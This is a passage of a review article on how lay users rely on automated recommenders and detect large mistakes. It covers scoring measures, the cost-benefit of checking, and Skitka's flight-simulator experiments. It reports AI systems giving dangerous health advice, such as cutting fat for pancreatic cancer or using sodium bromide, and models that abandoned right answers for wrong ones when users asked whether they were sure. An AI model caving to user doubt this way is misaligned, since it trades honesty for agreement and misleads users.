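# Appropriate reliance on automated recommendations and how lay users detect large mistakes

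## What appropriate reliance means and how it fails

Appropriate reliance means following an automated system in the cases where it is right and departing from it in the cases where it is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, first studied the problem in autopilots and industrial controllers. Through search engines and chatbots, anyone with a phone now faces it too. People without special training get health answers, price estimates and instructions from automated systems that are right most of the time and sometimes badly wrong.

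A search about diet and cancer shows the problem. Google places AI Overviews, short summaries written by a generative model, above its ordinary search results. In early January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of their health content. Its most serious example, relayed in Report's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* (2026), was a summary advising people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said patients should do the opposite. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", Search Engine Journal reported. Patients who follow it may eat too few calories, lose weight and become unfit for chemotherapy or surgery, according to 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Google снова поймали на вредных для здоровья советах*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation.

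Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual. The second claim may well be true. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine generated claims lacked support in the cited source. An unsupported claim can still be correct, so this is not an error rate. Chatbots look worse in a medical test. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". How often a system is right depends heavily on what people ask it, and someone with a single question rarely knows which accuracy rate applies.

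The search summary is a recommender, any automated system that offers a person an estimate, answer or course of action to accept or reject. The patient who reads it is a lay user, a person without professional training in the task or in how the recommender works. A patient who cuts out fat because of the summary is over-relying, which means accepting recommendations that are wrong. Another patient, who has read about the scandal and now dismisses a correct summary saying that jaundice needs urgent attention, is under-relying, which means rejecting recommendations that are right. Both patients fail at appropriate reliance, and a remedy for over-reliance could easily cause under-reliance.

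### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still takes as its starting point, distinguishes trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. They link the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

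Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of automation. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also distrust a system and have to use it anyway. People's behaviour can even contradict their stated attitudes. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others.

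Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly eight in ten American adults said they were likely to look online for answers about symptoms and conditions. Nearly two thirds of those, according to 24 Канал, considered AI-generated results somewhat or very reliable. They may follow those results, but the survey recorded only their opinion of AI-generated results in general, and that opinion may be sound for most of the answers they get.

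Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is often false. Designers who want an alarm to miss nothing set it to go off easily, and if the danger is rare, most of the alarms will be false, even when the sensor is quite good. Misuse shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and it depends on workload and on how reliable and consistent the automation has been, among other things.

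Lee and See give an example of each. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Both examples treat reliance as a choice of whether to leave a machine in charge, and Lee and See call this a simplification because reliance usually comes in degrees. Over-reliance and under-reliance apply to single recommendations, so one person can commit both with the same chatbot.

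### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Over-reliance names an outcome. Two further terms name ways of arriving at it.

Automation bias is using a recommender's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. An example is a person who meant to compare three medical pages but closes the browser after reading the summary at the top. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. The standard example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

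The resulting errors take two forms. Skitka defined both in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, using a simple flight task. Students at a 1990s desktop computer used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft's symbol passed a marker on a map. An automated aid prompted them when something needed a response. On a few occasions, the aircraft passed a marker and the aid gave no prompt. A student who then failed to press the button made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. On a few other occasions, the aid called for a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. A student who obeyed made a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it.

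*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, attributes errors after wrong advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, instead attributes both kinds of error to automation bias and treats bias and complacency as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from a think tank at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" more loosely, for excessive reliance on AI systems in general. The narrower meaning is more useful because a person can over-rely on a system without automation bias, by accepting a wrong answer after an honest effort to check it. Urging that person to think harder would not help much.

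A single chatbot answer can lead a user into both commission and omission errors. The medical case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet, took sodium bromide instead, and was hospitalized with psychosis. His doctors later asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, it again suggested bromide salt and didn't warn about the dangers of taking too much. A user makes a commission error by acting on this suggestion when any reference work on poisons contradicts it, and an omission error by taking the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

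### The size of a mistake and its visibility

A large mistake is a recommendation that is much further from the truth, or much more harmful to follow, than the recommender's usual error. Replacing salt with bromide is a clear example. The size of a mistake and how easily a user can notice it vary separately, so even large mistakes can go unnoticed.

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, gives the example of a chatbot that names Johnny Cash as an accomplished Canadian singer. Country music fans will spot the error at once, and it will harm almost nobody. The bromide answer could put a man in hospital, and the error is harder to recognise because the answer reads like a competent reply to a chemistry question. Noticing a wrong estimate also depends on what the reader already knows. A rent estimate at double the going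 rate looks absurd to the neighbours but normal to someone who arrived in the city last week.

People can detect a large mistake only if they have something to compare the answer with, or a reason to look for it. Their own estimate can be enough, even a rough one, because a large error falls outside the rough range. They can also compare the answer with another source, such as a second page, an instrument or a professional. People who have neither need some sign that this particular answer deserves a check, which may prompt them to find a source that reveals the mistake.

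The students in Skitka's flight task had gauges and a map on the same screen as the aid, and the experimenters had told them that these instruments were always accurate but the aid was not. They could in principle spot any mistake the aid made by glancing at the instruments. Lay users of a search summary or a chatbot usually have no such instruments to check against.

People often have no independent idea of the right answer, since they mostly ask a recommender because they don't know it. Passi and colleagues note that experts may have the knowledge to check an output, while novices will probably need help and reminders to do so. Partial knowledge can be worse than none. A cancer patient who has heard for decades that fatty food is unhealthy will find the wrong summary reassuring because it matches what they have heard.

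Google's summaries link to some sources that readers can compare, but opening and reading them takes the time the summary was meant to save. A link is also weaker evidence than it seems if one claim in nine goes beyond what the linked page supports. Asking again is easier, but it is a poor check. The doctors who repeated the salt question to ChatGPT got the same answer, bromide. According to 24 Канал, the Guardian's journalists repeated a health search and got different answers drawn from different sources, which signals a problem but doesn't show which answer is right. Passi and colleagues describe language models that apologised for a right answer and replaced it with a wrong one when a user asked whether they were sure. That observation dates from 2024 and concerns the models of that time, but the underlying problem is more general, because a second answer from the same system is not an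 independent source.

Most of what users notice gives them little reason to check an answer. Earlier answers were fine, and the new one arrives quickly, at length and in fluent prose, which Passi and colleagues report that people often take as signs of accuracy. A warning is the one cue to check that Google could easily supply. The company says its summaries inform people when they should seek expert advice or verify what they have read, but Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that it plays down the warning that its medical advice may be wrong. People also tend to search for medical information when they are frightened. Stephanie Parker of the charity Marie Curie told the Guardian that inaccurate information can seriously harm people who turn to the internet when worried or in crisis.

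Sometimes the tone of an answer gives people a reason to check it. A resident physician writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation in response to a mildly abnormal test result. The patient believed the recommendation but found it dramatic enough to take to a doctor, who could see that the result did not justify it. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that alarming mistakes may be more likely to bring people to someone who can correct them. Advice to eat less fat or use a different salt is not alarming, and a person can follow it at home without consulting anyone.

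### Two tasks for the user

To rely on a recommender appropriately, a person has to judge how often to follow it in general, based on how good it is at that kind of question, and also spot the particular recommendations that are wrong.

Lee and See have terms for the difference. Trust is well *calibrated* when its level matches what the system can do. It has good *resolution* when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. A person with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one. Trust is *specific* when it follows the system's separate functions, or moment-to-moment changes in its capability, instead of an overall impression. Broad calibration is enough for the first task, but the second needs very high specificity, down to the single answer. This ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is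 distinct from how often a person follows recommendations.

A user can become less over-reliant without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a recommender gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts them all. A warning then makes her more cautious, and she rejects 20 answers without any idea which are wrong. On average, she will reject 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. Her over-reliance falls from 10 cases to 8, which a study could report as a success, but she now has 18 cases of under-reliance. Her ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers was zero before the warning and has not improved. If she had rejected only 5 answers, all of them wrong, she would have accepted more of the recommender's output and relied on it far more appropriately.

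A person can also succeed at the first task and appear to fail at the second. Passi and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should clearly follow the AI. On the rare occasion when it is wrong, a scorer who looks only at outcomes will record over-reliance, although the person chose the best policy available. That verdict seems harsh for a trivia question, but less so when a rare wrong answer could lead to the wrong decision about a patient's operation. Whether always following the AI is good enough depends on how much harm its rare mistakes do and how much effort it would take to catch them.

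Research has not always distinguished the two tasks. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and kept 22. They excluded several that had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. A user who agrees with everything an accurate system recommends will score well on all of these measures but would also accept its worst mistake. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so the better-measured studies are mostly about people in the lay user's position.

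## Theory: how reliance is scored and when checking pays

In an experiment on advice, the easiest thing to count is how often people end up agreeing with the recommender. This is a poor score because it goes up with every recommendation a person accepts, right or wrong. In an invented example, three people judge whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing a recommender's verdict. Each person is right about 60 reviews at first, and the recommender is right about 80. Each person and the recommender agree from the start on 60 reviews, with both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the recommender is right 30 times and the person 10 times.

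Nina always accepts the recommender's answer. Omar switches to the recommender's answer in 21 of the 30 disagreements where it is right, and keeps his own in 4 of the 10 where he is right. Ruth switches in 24 of the 30 and keeps her own in 8 of the 10. None of them changes an answer that matches the recommender's. The table gives their results on four common scores, calculated with the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how overestimating one's own competence affects reliance.

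| Score | Formula | Nina | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the recommender's ÷ all answers | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the recommender's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 100% | 67.5% | 65% |
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all answers | 80% | 75% | 82% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 75% | 62.5% | 80% |

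Omar and Ruth have almost the same agreement and switching scores, but Omar gives in to 6 of the 10 wrong verdicts he could have resisted and Ruth to only 2. Their accuracy differs, but Nina, who doesn't judge any of the verdicts, is more accurate than Omar and comes within two points of Ruth. Her 80% is the recommender's own accuracy, so she would score 99% with a recommender that was right 99% of the time.

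### Scoring estimates

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. Deviation is the distance between the recommender's estimate, m, and the person's final estimate, u:

deviation = |m − u|

Weight of advice also needs the person's first estimate, u1, made before seeing the advice, and compares it with the revised estimate, u2:

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

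A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used both measures when they had lay users price apartments with a model's help.

Suppose the market rent for a flat is 1,000 a month, but a recommender estimates it at 2,000. A tenant first guesses 1,200, then moves to 1,600 after seeing the estimate. The deviation is 400 and the weight of advice is 400/800, or 0.5. The advice has tripled his error, from 200 to 600. If the recommender had correctly said 1,000, the weight would still be 0.5 if he moved halfway, to 1,100, but his error would have halved. Neither formula contains the true value, so a researcher has to compute the scores separately for good and bad estimates. A person who can tell them apart will put a high weight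 on the good ones and a low weight on the bad ones.

Another weakness of deviation is that it can be small even when someone hasn't relied on the recommender. A newcomer to the city who guesses 1,900 on her own and keeps that guess ends up only 100 away from the recommendation. Weight of advice avoids this problem, but because it is a proportion, it can be the same for a move of 100 towards a slightly wrong figure and a move of 400 towards a badly wrong one.

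In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, saw advice generated with GPT-4o, and estimated again. Weight of advice can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3 when the formula is used without absolute values. Bo and colleagues dropped values above 5 or below −5.

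They also had to decide how far a person must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. Among participants who saw plain advice, 91% of responses to helpful advice counted as reliance if any move towards it was enough, but only 47% did if the person had to adopt it almost completely. The stricter cut-off also raised the share of responses counted as resisting unhelpful advice from 15% to 68%. The same people can look gullible or cautious depending on the cut-off, so a rate of over-reliance on numerical advice means little without the cut-off used to calculate it.

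### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates for scoring reliance when answers are either right or wrong. Many later experiments have adopted them. Both rates require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and once after.

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right

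relative self-reliance = own answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Omar's relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and his relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Ruth scores 0.80 on both. Nina scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, the pattern that blanket trust produces. If Omar became more trusting, he might switch in 27 of the 30 cases and keep his answer in 1 of the 10. His relative AI reliance would rise to 0.90 and his relative self-reliance would fall to 0.10, but a study that reported only the first rate would show an improvement.

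A person who decides by coin toss whether to follow the advice will follow right and wrong advice equally often, so their rates of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice will add up to about 1. Omar follows 70% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice, for a total of 1.10, so he barely discriminates between them. Bo and colleagues instead divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice, and a ratio of 1 means no discrimination. Omar follows 60% of the wrong advice, so his ratio is 0.70/0.60, or 1.17. Real people who saw plain GPT-4o advice on difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test also had a ratio of 1.17.

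Comparing the two rates in this way suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' results. Each of their 199 participants judged 16 hotel reviews with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They therefore switched to follow wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to follow right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants seem mostly to have been reluctant to switch.

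Another group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Its relative AI reliance was 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and its relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not significantly different. The gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice grew from about 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, so this group distinguished between the two, but only slightly.

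In other experiments, people came closer to trusting the AI whether or not it was right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones. The example group's relative self-reliance was also 1 to 25 percentage points lower than among people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide an uneven result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

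Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases in which the person and the recommender agree from the start. If the answer never changes, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves. The exclusion makes sense for measuring reliance, but it also leaves out the mistakes that the person and the recommender share, which are an important kind of failure. For example, neither rate counts a cancer patient who already believes that fat is harmful and reads a search summary that agrees. Omar, Nina and Ruth each had 10 of these uncounted mistakes.

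Both rates also require a first answer, which people outside experiments seldom write down and often don't have. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first can be a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore find less over-reliance than they would if people only read the recommendation.

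### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from general trust more cleanly. Engineers and psychologists developed it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. Applied to advice, it assumes that the user forms an impression of how right each recommendation is. Right recommendations look right more often than wrong ones do, but the impressions overlap. The user accepts any recommendation that looks right enough to pass a threshold.

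Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right recommendations make and the average impression that wrong ones make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the user accepts readily. If H is the share of right recommendations that the user follows, and F the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

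c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Omar, with H = 0.70 and F = 0.60, has a d′ of 0.27 and a c of −0.39. He accepts readily and discriminates poorly. Ruth, with 0.80 and 0.20, has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0.

Suppose Omar now reads a warning and becomes more cautious, but no better at judging verdicts. His threshold moves, while his d′ stays at 0.27. If he then follows 30% of right recommendations, the formula implies that he follows about 21% of wrong ones, and Bo and colleagues' ratio rises from 1.17 to about 1.4. The ratio is easier to understand than d′, but it can increase through caution alone. Using d′ requires assuming that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread.

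Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used signal detection somewhat differently, with d′ measuring how well people did the task itself. Their 131 participants sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a later session, with made-up advice presented as coming from an AI. The average d′ was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it, so the advice helped overall. In the second session, d′ was 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. People who relied appropriately would have gained from right advice and lost almost nothing from wrong advice. In the group with neutral instructions, right advice raised d′ by about 1.5 and wrong advice lowered it by about 0.7, so some of the overall gain came from a general tendency to follow advice that was mostly right.

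Participants accepted 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. The formula for accepting advice gives a d′ of about 1.2 for those rates, which looks much better than Omar's. But the rates include cases in which the participant had already chosen the same answer, and a person who knows the right answer will accept right advice without evaluating it. Acceptance rates therefore reflect both knowledge of the task and judgement of the recommender.

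Rare failures are hard to study with any of these scores. If a recommender is wrong once in 100 answers, a participant who sees 200 answers has only about two chances to show whether she can spot a mistake. Peters and Scharlau handled this imbalance with a Bayesian model whose results reflect the greater uncertainty about the wrong-advice cases. Schemmer and colleagues made half the advice wrong, which gives more data on wrong advice but makes the recommender much less reliable than the ones people use every day.

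### Lost value

Signal detection counts every wrong recommendation equally, however serious its consequences. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much value a person loses, and splits that loss into the part caused by following the recommender too often or too rarely and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases.

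They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the recommender's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better one. Four quantities go into the calculation:

- R₀ is the payoff from the better of two fixed policies, always following the recommender or always keeping one's own answer.
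- R is the payoff of the ideal decision-maker.
- Rᵐ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the recommender exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases in which to do it.
- B is what the person actually achieves.

The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Omar's 40 disagreements with the recommender show how this works if each right answer is worth one point. Always following the recommender earns 30, so R₀ is 30. An ideal decision-maker, who always knows which answer is right, earns 40. Omar followed the recommender 27 times. The most he could have earned at that rate is 37, by following it only in cases where it was right and keeping his own answer in the other 13. He earned 25. His reliance loss is therefore (40 − 37)/10, or 0.3, and his discrimination loss is (37 − 25)/10, or 1.2,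 so he lost four times as much by choosing the wrong cases to follow as by following too rarely.

The example also explains a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. Omar seems to under-rely, because he would do better by always following the recommender, but he also seems to over-rely, because most of his errors come from accepting wrong verdicts. Guo and colleagues resolve this by using both terms only for how often someone follows the recommender overall. By that definition, Omar under-relies slightly (27 times instead of 30), and his main problem is discrimination between right and wrong verdicts. The usual case-by-case definitions are still useful, but readers of a claim that "users over-rely" need to know which definition the researchers used.

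Nina always follows the recommendation, so there is only one way to follow as often as she does, and Rᵐ equals B. Her discrimination loss is therefore 0, while her reliance loss is 1.0. A discrimination loss of 0 can mean that a person judges perfectly when to follow or that she doesn't judge at all, so it has to be read alongside the reliance loss.

The framework can also account for the size of a mistake. Suppose that accepting one of the 10 wrong verdicts loses 50 points. Always following the recommender is then a bad policy, and the better fixed policy is to keep one's own answer, which earns 10. Omar's discrimination loss is about 2.1 if he accepts that verdict and only 0.4 if it is one of the four he resists. His relative self-reliance is 0.40 either way. But this advantage depends on the payoffs that researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues paid their participants 12 cents for every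 right answer, so an analysis based on those payments would again weight all mistakes equally.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of the lost value. Nearly all of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If that is typical, measures that only raise or lower trust would help little, and users need help deciding which answers to accept.

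In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. A finding of poor teamwork under those conditions is therefore weak evidence about people's judgement.

The calculation assumes that people form their own answer on every case and look at the recommender's answer before deciding. It also depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each case, which nobody knows exactly. Treating every case as fully knowable, as in Omar's example, gives an upper bound on what people could have achieved. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

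### The measures that studies report

Most studies still report simpler scores. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review, 16 report accuracy and 13 report over-reliance. Ten report relative AI reliance and 9 report relative self-reliance. Under-reliance, agreement and switching each appear in 8, and only 5 experiments report accuracy with initial disagreement.

At least five of the 22 studies must have measured over-reliance without measuring under-reliance, so an intervention that made people reject advice indiscriminately would look successful in them. At least one study reports relative AI reliance without relative self-reliance, so an intervention that made people accept all advice would look successful there.

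Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Ten of the experiments count any acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person had the same wrong answer beforehand. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude such cases. Two assess whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. These methods can give different over-reliance rates for the same session, so comparing percentages across studies is risky.

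None of these common scores gives extra weight to large mistakes. A study can show that an interface reduced over-reliance from 40% to 30% without showing whether the mistakes people still accepted were harmless or could put them in hospital.

### When checking pays

Telling correct recommendations from wrong ones more reliably usually takes effort. A person has to open a second page, do a calculation or phone a pharmacist, which isn't worth doing for every answer. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes.

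Let e be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss from following a wrong one, d the chance that a check catches the error, and k the cost of checking. Someone who never checks has an expected loss of e × L. Someone who checks pays k and still suffers the errors that the check fails to catch, for a total of k + e × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper if

e × d × L > k

In words, the error rate, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the loss avoided, must exceed the cost of checking.

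Suppose a recommender has an error rate of 0.05, a check catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error causes a loss of 100. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, so checking is worthwhile if the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of 2. If the error rate falls to 0.01, the benefit falls to 0.6, and the user should not check. If the loss at that lower error rate is 1,000, the benefit is 6, and checking is worthwhile again. When a recommender becomes more accurate, users therefore have good reason to stop checking restaurant tips but little reason to stop checking doses of medicine, where an error can do far more harm.

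Checking can also lead a person to reject a right answer. Suppose that in the first example this happens for 2% of right answers, and that each such rejection also costs 100. That adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9. The expected benefit of checking falls from 3 to 1.1, which is less than its cost of 2. Checking against an unreliable second source can therefore easily be a waste of effort.

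A sign that an answer may be wrong can make that answer worth checking even when checking every answer is not worthwhile. If the earlier recommender, with an error rate of 0.01 and a loss of 100, marks 5% of its answers as doubtful and one in ten of those is wrong, checking a marked answer has an expected benefit of 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, well above the cost of 2. The expected benefit of checking an unmarked answer is only about 0.3. The user should therefore check the marked answers and accept the others, which means examining half of all the errors while checking only one answer in twenty. The mark helps only because errors are much more common among marked answers. A warning on every answer would not help, because the error rate among marked answers would still be 0.01.

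Whether errors follow a pattern matters for the same reason. Schemmer and colleagues say that people can learn to recognise systematic errors but not random ones. If all errors are random, they argue, a person should always follow either their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is right more often. That holds for someone who has only the case and the answer. With an outside source, a person can catch even a random error, as when a shopper adds up a bill that a faulty till has totalled wrongly. For lay users with little knowledge of the subject, d probably depends more on access to such a source than on skill at judging the recommender's answers.

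### Whether over-reliance can be rational

If checking is sometimes not worth the effort, some over-reliance is rational. A user who accepts 1,000 trivial answers from a recommender that is right 99% of the time will accept about ten wrong ones, and may still have made the best use of her time. An experimenter who counts every accepted error as a failure would penalize her for skipping checks that weren't worthwhile.

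People seem to weigh effort against stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to over-rely when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Bo and colleagues suggest a similar reason why participants often disregarded advice that left the final calculation to them, and some researchers think people neglect explanations for the same reason. Over-reliance in a low-paid online experiment may partly result from the low pay.

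The objection's arithmetic is correct, but users rarely know the numbers. They are likely to underestimate a recommender's error rate because they learn it mostly from the errors they notice. If the true rate is 0.05 and a user notices one error in five, she will estimate it at 0.01. In the illustration above, that underestimate is enough to make a worthwhile check seem a waste of time, so she would check too little even though she was acting sensibly on her experience.

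The average loss from an error is just as hard to learn from experience. Suppose that a recommender makes 10 errors in every 1,000 answers. Nine of them cause a loss of 100 each and one causes a loss of 5,000, for an average of 590. If a check catches 60% of errors, its expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.6 × 590, or about 3.5, so checking is worthwhile even if the effort counts as a loss of 2. But a user who has asked 100 questions has about a 90% chance of never having met the largest error. Any errors she has met each caused a loss of 100, and if all errors were that small, checking wouldn't be worth the effort. Most users of a recommender that makes rare but large mistakes will therefore conclude from experience that they can stop checking, and the few who conclude otherwise will do so only after a large loss.

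Without the numbers, people fall back on how much they trust the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often, and those who trusted it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". That is reasonable, but trust in a system as a whole doesn't show which answers need checking. People's confidence isn't a dependable guide either. On the law school questions, Bo and colleagues found that it grew more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

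The exact error rate matters less when the stakes are high. With a loss of 1,000 and the same check as before, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about one answer in 300 is wrong. A user who is about to take a medicine or sign a contract can therefore decide to check without knowing whether the recommender errs once in 20 answers or once in 200. But she has to recognise that the stakes are high, and the question may not make that obvious. The man who ended up taking bromide had asked only about table salt.

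## Simulator experiments: automation bias and missed failures

Effort and stakes explain some over-reliance, but in Skitka's flight task people also missed mistakes they could have caught by glancing at accurate instruments. Eighty students took part, half with an automated aid and half without. Each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 scored events in all. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on another six, for instance by reporting that a normal gauge was in the red zone. By Skitka's count, the aid was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its directives.

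Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly half followed five or six. The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, on average, than those who worked alone.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
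|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6.0 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The 6.0 follows from the group's other averages.) With the aid, students responded correctly to about 11 more ordinary events, but to about 6 fewer of the 12 events on which it failed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands and hurts when it falls, with taller trees falling harder. Skitka's students were better off without the aid if an error on one of the 12 failures does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on an ordinary event.

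### Errors without too much trust

Skitka's students underrated the aid, which does not fit the common explanation that people over-rely on a system because they trust it too much. On average they guessed that it announced 81.35% of events and that 81.89% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. All 40 correctly recalled that the other instruments were accurate. Three said that the aid was 100% reliable, but even they estimated elsewhere in the questionnaire that it sometimes failed.

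If trust alone determined how much people rely on an aid, a group that underrated the aid should have followed it too little. Trust would no longer explain reliance if we counted everyone who follows an aid without checking as trusting it, whatever they write on a questionnaire, because the two words would then mean the same thing.

The questionnaire answers suggest delegation instead. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, or that it made their responses more accurate, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of .44 to .66). They answered after the task, so some may only have been describing what they had just done. It is unclear whether students who thought the aid was more reliable made more errors, because Skitka's table and text contradict each other.

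Later work also finds a loose connection between trust and behaviour. According to slides from the National Academies, the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it is positive but often low, and neither should be used to measure the other.

If this is right, telling users how often a recommender errs will do little to help people in the students' position. The students already believed that the aid failed about one time in five, and they could see the instruments that would have shown its failures.

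### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

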